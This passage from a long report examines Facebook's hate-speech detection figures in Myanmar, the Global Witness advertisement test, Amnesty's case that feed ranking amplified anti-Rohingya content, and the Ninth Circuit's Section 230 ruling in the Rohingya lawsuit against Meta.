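| Q1 2020 | 51,000 | 83% | 42,300 | 8,700 |
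| Q2 2020 | 280,000 | 97.8% | 273,800 | 6,200 |

The proactive rate rises almost continuously. It went from 63% in the third quarter of 2018 to 83% in the first quarter of 2020, mostly because Facebook removed far fewer posts that users had reported. The number of posts that Facebook found itself was nearly the same in both quarters, at about 40,000 and 42,000.

That may be because there was less hate speech, and software was finding posts that users would otherwise have reported. But users may also have given up reporting, or Facebook may have acted on fewer of their reports. According to PhoneArena's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, internal documents from around 2019 described Facebook cutting the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and making other changes that reduced complaints. Those changes would have made the software look more successful than it was. The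 account covers the whole company, so it doesn't establish what happened in Myanmar.

In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook found more than six times as many posts on its own as in the previous quarter. This increase is the best evidence in Facebook's own data that its software had improved, but it could also have other causes, such as more hate speech before the November election or more mistaken removals.

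Frankel's reasoning shows how hard it is to interpret removals. He told Mizzima that the fall from 55,000 to 50,000 was part of a downward trend in hate speech. By that logic, the later jump to 280,000 would mean that hate speech had increased more than fivefold, but he presented it as progress in enforcement. Either reading could be right, and a count of removals isn't enough to determine which.

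### Why 97.8% may mean almost nothing

A proactive rate leaves out every hateful post that Facebook never acted on. In a hypothetical example, users publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 1,000 of them. Its software found 978 of those, and users reported the other 22. The proactive rate is 97.8 percent, although 99,000 hateful posts remain on the site.

proactive rate = 978 ÷ 1,000 = 97.8%

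recall = 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1%

The other 99,000 posts stay up and don't affect the proactive rate. If users stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100% and recall would fall slightly. This is a particular problem in Myanmar, where Facebook had said users reported very little.

Facebook removed 280,000 hateful posts and comments in Myanmar over three months in mid-2020. The published figures are compatible with it having caught half of all such content, which would imply a total of 560,000, or 5%, which would imply 5.6 million.

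Facebook's staff did try to estimate recall, as the public learned in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents. The estimates were low:

- **All of Facebook.** Researchers put removals at less than 5% of all hate speech, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Zuckerberg had given Congress a figure of 94%, which covered only the hate speech that the company found.
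- **All of Facebook, September 2019.** An employee cited estimates that the company acted on about 2% of hate speech and did not expect much improvement without a major change of strategy, according to Gizmodo.
- **Views of hate speech.** PhoneArena gave a figure of 3% to 5% for automated removals. This measures how often people saw the removed posts, so one widely read post counts for more than many obscure ones.
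- **Afghanistan.** A researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of the hate speech that users posted there, CBS News reported.

None of these is an estimate for Myanmar. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* named Myanmar among the countries where the documents showed gaps in Facebook's ability to stop hate speech, but gave no rate. A company spokeswoman said reporting on the leak relied on selected documents, which it mischaracterised and presented without context.

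Facebook's detection in Myanmar might have been better than the average because the company had given the country a special team in 2018, or worse because there was so little Burmese text to learn from. The Afghan estimate suggests how poorly detection could work in a poor country with less widely supported languages, but it doesn't measure detection in Burmese.

### The cost of catching more

Facebook could have caught a larger share of hate speech by setting its software to flag anything remotely suspicious. But most posts are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

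Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 post in 1,000 is hateful, and that a classifier catches 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 hateful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = about 9%

Roughly ten out of eleven flags are wrong, even though the classifier sounds excellent. If Facebook deleted everything it flagged, most of the deleted posts would be harmless. It could instead send every flag to reviewers, which takes a lot of reviewers, or set a stricter threshold. If the stricter threshold caught only 40 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, precision would be 80%, but 60 hateful posts would stay up. Low recall is therefore partly a choice, and a company with more Burmese-speaking reviewers could set a looser threshold and catch more hateful posts.

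People in Myanmar noticed the false alarms before the end of 2018. Rio reported a "visible increase in moderation errors" in the third quarter, for which Facebook reported a proactive rate of 63%. She gave no count, and her group followed the problem so closely that it may have noticed errors others missed.

In one clear error in October, Facebook took down the page of the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency, a small news outlet, for nearly ten hours. The agency had covered a rally addressed by Wirathu, a monk whom Facebook had banned, and posted photographs of it. The agency's founder, Paing Soe Oo, suspected that software had recognised Wirathu or the banners of Min Aung Hlaing, and compared the mistake with the "kalar" removals of 2017. Facebook replied that automation only flagged posts and that people reviewed them. If so, a reviewer mistook a news report for propaganda.

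Such mistakes can also inflate the published figures, which counted the posts Facebook had acted on as hate speech. If its software wrongly removed a thousand posts about chairs, both the number of removals and the proactive rate would rise unless the company later corrected the count. Facebook published no precision figure for Burmese alongside its proactive rates.

### Eight advertisements

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's detection of hate speech by submitting eight advertisements in Burmese. Each used a real example of hate speech against the Rohingya from the Fact-Finding Mission's report. Some called for killing Rohingya, some compared them to animals, and others demanded their exclusion. Facebook reviews advertisements before they run, mostly with automated tools. The group set a future publication date, waited for Facebook's decision and deleted the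 advertisements before they were published, according to Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022), which reproduces the group's findings.

Facebook approved all eight.

The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022) noted that the sample was small, and Meta later made the same objection to similar tests elsewhere. Still, missing all eight advertisements is hard to reconcile with a high catch rate. If the review had caught half of such advertisements, and each decision had been independent, the chance of missing all eight would have been 1 in 256. At a catch rate of 20%, it would have been about 1 in 6, so the test gives little indication of whether the true rate was 1% or 20%.

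A bigger problem is that the eight decisions may not have been independent. Global Witness submitted the text as images, so Facebook's software had to extract the Burmese text before classifying it. If it couldn't, all eight ads would have passed for the same reason, and the classifier for ordinary posts might still have worked. Meta has also said that it can review ads again after they start running, but Global Witness never let these ads run.

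Global Witness had reasonable answers to some of this. Meta says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard than ordinary posts, and the group had chosen plain language with no coded expressions. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board* (2023) added results from other countries. Meta had accepted all 12 hateful advertisements in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, and all 12 in a Norwegian test, three of which were in English. In the United States, it rejected at least some advertisements containing death threats or election falsehoods.

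The Norwegian result makes the Burmese result weaker evidence about Burmese classifiers in particular. Norway has no Zawgyi problem, and English is the language for which Facebook had the most training data, so the faults in Meta's review of advertisements evidently went well beyond Myanmar. Whatever the cause, an advertisement calling for the deaths of Rohingya would have been approved.

Meta did not reply to Global Witness about the Myanmar test. Frankel told the Associated Press that the company had built a team of Burmese speakers, banned the army and invested in Burmese-language technology. He did not explain why the eight advertisements had passed.

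### Moderation since January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would use its automated systems mainly against illegal and "high-severity" violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech at the same time.

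Kaplan did not discuss Myanmar. A call to kill Rohingya might still count as severe enough for automatic detection, but a post calling them illegal "Bengalis" probably would not. For such posts, Facebook would again depend on user reports, which Su had said in 2018 were not enough.

Anti-Rohingya material was still easy to find on Facebook in 2026. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with serious hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over a year, and assessed 232 from Facebook against international human rights standards. The Burma Human Rights Network also publishes examples every month. According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), in August 2026 the network recorded a fabricated video on Facebook that cast Rohingya as part of a plot to seize Arakan (Rakhine).

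Ashley Kinseth, who wrote that article, argued that such hatred was growing while Facebook cut back its "already limited moderation". The monitoring supports her view that the hatred persisted, but it can't show that the 2025 policy made things worse. That would require comparable counts from before and after the change, and the war in Rakhine and the genocide case gave people other reasons to post about the Rohingya.

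Some of the danger to Rohingya now also comes from content that isn't in Burmese. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two Facebook clips appeared to show young Rohingya insulting Malays. Police believe the clips led to the attack, and a Rohingya man shown in them said somebody had misused his photograph. Kinseth described a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos, spread by bots and fake accounts. Even a perfect classifier trained on written Burmese would be little use against such a campaign.

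The day before the genocide ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called for stronger moderation in Myanmar's languages and more openness about enforcement. Eight years earlier, BSR had asked Facebook for Myanmar's prevalence figures.

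## Did Facebook's own design spread the hatred, and can Meta be held liable?

The prevalence figures that BSR requested would have measured how often people in Myanmar saw hate speech on Facebook, but not how often feed ranking was the reason they saw it. For years the company presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, and said it had moderated their posts poorly, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). The human rights organisation Amnesty International rejected that account in September 2022, arguing that Facebook's software had actively promoted anti-Rohingya posts and that Meta therefore owed the Rohingya compensation.

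### Amnesty's case against feed ranking

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) bases its argument on how Meta makes money. The longer people stay on Facebook, the more advertisements they see, so the company built its ranking and recommendation software to hold their attention. Inflammatory posts tend to hold it best, so the software shows them to more people. If that is right, removing hateful posts one at a time can never be enough, because the software keeps promoting the ones that moderators miss.

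Amnesty drew on the Fact-Finding Mission's work, accounts from Rohingya refugees and Myanmar activists, and the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The leaked documents include company research from 2016, which found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019, an employee who was leaving or had left wrote that there was "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech flourish. Another memo, from December 2019, argued that Facebook could never remove everything harmful but could at least stop magnifying it.

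These documents are good evidence that some of Meta's staff believed what Amnesty argued. But they concern Facebook as a whole. The 2016 research was about political groups in Germany, as The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020, and the two memos were written two years after the attacks on the Rohingya.

Most of the Myanmar evidence in Amnesty's summary concerns what the company knew and how badly it moderated, and doesn't bear directly on how it ranked posts. Amnesty documents repeated warnings between 2012 and 2017, Facebook's single Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, the Mandalay riots, and Rohingya users who reported posts and saw nothing happen.

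One episode suggests that Facebook's design helped spread hateful posts. Activists in Myanmar had started a campaign against hate speech called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and Facebook supported it with a set of digital stickers that users could post under hateful content. According to an activist who worked on the campaign, Facebook's software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed it to more people. This is plausible, because ranking of this kind promotes posts that draw comments, regardless of what the comments contain. But it is one person's account, and it has no figures for how many more people saw the posts.

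Amnesty's conclusion about Myanmar is therefore partly an inference. The software favoured provocative posts in general, and Myanmar had a great many of them, so the software probably favoured those too. I see no obvious reason why Myanmar would have been an exception.

The size of the effect is unclear. For example, one post attacking a human rights defender got more than 1,000 shares, but we can't tell from that number how many people would have seen and shared it if Facebook had shown the newest posts first.

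Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its software from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta replied that its investments in Myanmar "in response to the events in 2017 have been significant", but that it could not discuss the earlier period because of ongoing lawsuits. It did not rebut the claim about ranking or supply the data that could test it.

BSR had found Facebook only "directly linked" to the harm. Amnesty International concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to it and so owed the Rohingya a remedy under the UN's Guiding Principles. It called on Meta to pay compensation and to change its business model and algorithms. But the Guiding Principles are not binding law, so Rohingya who wanted to force Meta to pay had to go to court.

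### The lawsuit in California

The main lawsuit began in December 2021 in a California state court. The plaintiff, a woman who had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father, sued as "Jane Doe" on behalf of herself and other Rohingya, and sought at least $150 billion. A second anonymous plaintiff joined later. They argued that Facebook was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent.

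Meta had the case moved to a federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year time limit. On 28 April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal. They held unanimously that Section 230 protected Meta and did not say whether the ruling on the time limit was correct.

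Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Someone defamed in a letter to a newspaper can sue the newspaper for printing it, but generally can't sue a website over a user's comment.

The judges assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, as American courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the outset. The only issue at that point is whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if they could prove those allegations. No court has tested whether Facebook's software promoted hatred of the Rohingya or whether that led to violence. The case also ended before Meta would normally have had to hand over internal records.

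The opinion illustrates the plaintiffs' theory with a hypothetical user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists. The story attracts more likes, shares and angry comments than the recipe, so Facebook shows it to more people, who react in turn. The user learns to post conspiracy stories instead of recipes.

The plaintiffs also tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Myanmar's law should decide whether Meta was immune. The judges accepted that Myanmar had an interest in protecting people from harmful posts, but found too little evidence of that interest in its law. The plaintiffs' expert could not find any Myanmar case about a social media company.

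### How the judges applied Section 230

The Ninth Circuit uses a three-part test. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. it provides an online service;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material; and
3. somebody else provided that material.

Both sides agreed on the first part. On the second, the plaintiffs said they were suing over the design of a product and named three defects: Facebook rewarded users for extreme posts with likes, shares and comments, amplified those posts, and did not let people report posts in Burmese.

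The judges treated the rewards and the amplification as a single argument, because Facebook boosts posts that users react to, which then draw more reactions. Under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with content is part of publishing, even when users never asked for it.

The plaintiffs' best precedent was a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. The Ninth Circuit had allowed a lawsuit claiming that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The judges in the Rohingya case distinguished that decision because the danger of speeding did not depend on what anybody had posted, whereas the harm to the Rohingya depended on the content of the posts Facebook promoted.

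On the third part of the test, the judges asked whether Meta had helped make the posts unlawful. They compared Facebook to a provider of blank text boxes that people could use well or badly. The complaint did not plausibly allege that the software had treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts, or that Meta had urged anyone to write them.

Amnesty blames Meta for software that promoted whatever provoked people most, without regard to the consequences. But the court counted it in Meta's favour that the software promoted posts regardless of their content.

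### The argument about reporting in Burmese

The claim about the third alleged defect might have fared better. Much of it was a complaint that Meta had moderated too little, which Section 230 clearly bars. But in a 2025 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit had held that the law does not necessarily bar a claim about a faulty reporting tool, because a company can improve the tool without having to monitor what users post.

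The Rohingya plaintiffs had alleged that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but could report posts only in English. Their lawyers mentioned this just once in their opening brief on appeal, and did not explain in their reply how the argument would overcome Section 230. The judges ruled that the plaintiffs had forfeited the argument, and did not decide whether it was right.

On 3 November 2026 a different Ninth Circuit panel let a similar claim against Meta go ahead. *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) concerned sex trafficking on Instagram, which Meta also owns. The judges held that Section 230 barred claims about recommendations, age checks and missing warnings, but not the claim that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report trafficking. Meta cited the Rohingya case in its defence, but the panel said that case did not help Meta because the plaintiffs there had forfeited the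 point.

The November ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, and the lower court must still decide whether the trafficking claim is valid under California law. Even so, the ruling suggests that the Rohingya plaintiffs' lawyers neglected their most promising argument. Strong facts supported that argument, since Facebook had no reporting tools in Burmese until nine months after the army's campaign began. But the plaintiffs would still have had to overcome the time limit and show that Facebook would have acted on reports in Burmese, even though it had very few people who could read the posts.

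### Why all three judges criticised the precedents

All three judges thought the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions had interpreted Section 230 too broadly, but a three-judge panel has to follow those decisions. The judges disagreed about whether this was the right case for correcting the earlier decisions.

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publishing" to traditional decisions such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something. She thought a company that recommends posts acts more like a direct marketer, a matchmaker or a recruiter than a publisher. If she had been free to decide, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya claims. She urged the court to reconsider the issue with a larger panel.

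Berzon relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 free-speech case in which the Supreme Court described platforms' decisions about how to order posts as "expressive choices". She reasoned that if ranking is Meta's own expression, a lawsuit over it is not about information that somebody else provided. Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument in a case against TikTok, whose software had recommended videos of a self-strangulation "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it.

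Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, agreed that the precedents were too generous to platforms and that *Moody* had cast doubt on them. But he wanted to wait for a case about modern software that tailors its recommendations to each person. He described Facebook's 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to users. He also doubted that Facebook was a "product". If it was not, the claims would probably fail even without Section 230.

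Berzon replied that the complaint did allege personalised recommendations, based on users' previous interests. Nelson's distinction also fits the facts poorly. The algorithm may have dated from 2009, but by 2017, when the worst violence took place, Facebook was using machine learning to predict how each user would react to a post. But the judges could consider only what the plaintiffs had alleged, and the complaint focused on the older system.

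In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman defended the existing precedents, arguing that promotion has always been part of publishing. Book publishers promote the books they print, and every decision to publish one thing gives it more attention than something else. If Section 230 stopped covering such choices, he warned, it would protect little more than file storage. He also pointed out that *Moody* never mentioned Section 230, and that arranging other people's posts does not turn them into the platform's own.

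Goldman argues persuasively that publishers promote what they publish. That doesn't fully answer Berzon, who can accept that Meta chose what to promote and still ask why a law about other people's words should protect Meta's own choice. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a court can separate recommending a post from what the post says. That is difficult in the Rohingya case, because the recommendations were harmful only if the posts were.

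He also complained that the judges had raised Section 230 on their own initiative when they could have ruled on the time limit. This is overstated, since the opinion records that Meta had relied on Section 230 in both courts. But he was right that even if a larger panel narrowed Section 230, the plaintiffs would still have to overturn the lower court's ruling that they had sued too late.

### The request for a rehearing

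In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before eleven Ninth Circuit judges. Their lawyers argued that a company should lose its immunity when it recommends dangerous posts to people likely to be swayed by them, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request in June, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its interpretation of Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

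No decision on the request and no appeal to the Supreme Court had come to light by early December 2026. On 3 November, the panel in the Instagram case still cited the April opinion, without indicating that the court had agreed to rehear it.

The Supreme Court could change the law through another case. It has passed up at least one chance, declining to hear an appeal by the daughter of a pastor murdered in a South Carolina church. She had accused Facebook of radicalising the killer (ABA Journal). In August 2026, Meta asked the justices to interpret Section 230 in a case that began in Nevada (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

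### Other attempts to hold Meta to account

Rohingya refugees and their supporters have also tried several other routes, none of which is known to have produced any compensation.

In December 2021 lawyers announced a parallel claim in the UK on behalf of Rohingya living outside the United States. Amnesty International still counted it as active in September 2022. Its current status is unclear.

Refugee groups in Bangladesh asked Meta for $1 million to fund education in the camps. According to Amnesty International, the UN had put the Rohingya's educational needs for 2022 at $70.5 million, and donors had funded 1.6% of that, or about $1.1 million. Meta refused, and the groups complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The American office that handles such complaints was considering theirs in 2022, and no outcome is known. The office can offer mediation but can't order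 a company to pay.

In January 2024 two Rohingya refugees asked the Delhi High Court to make Facebook curb hatred of Rohingya in India, including by changing how it promoted posts. The judges closed the case the same month, saying the refugees could use the complaints procedure in India's existing internet rules.

In January 2025 Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya activist who had lived in the Bangladesh camps, filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Human rights groups supported the complaint, which accused Meta of misleading investors about its role in the atrocities. The commission does not normally disclose whether it is investigating such complaints, and it is not known to have acted on this one.

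**The Gambia's request for records.** In 2020, The Gambia asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to provide evidence for its genocide case against Myanmar. A magistrate judge ordered Facebook in September 2021 to release material from accounts it had taken down. In December, a district judge partly reversed the order because a US privacy law still protected users' deleted communications. The International Court of Justice has since decided the genocide case.
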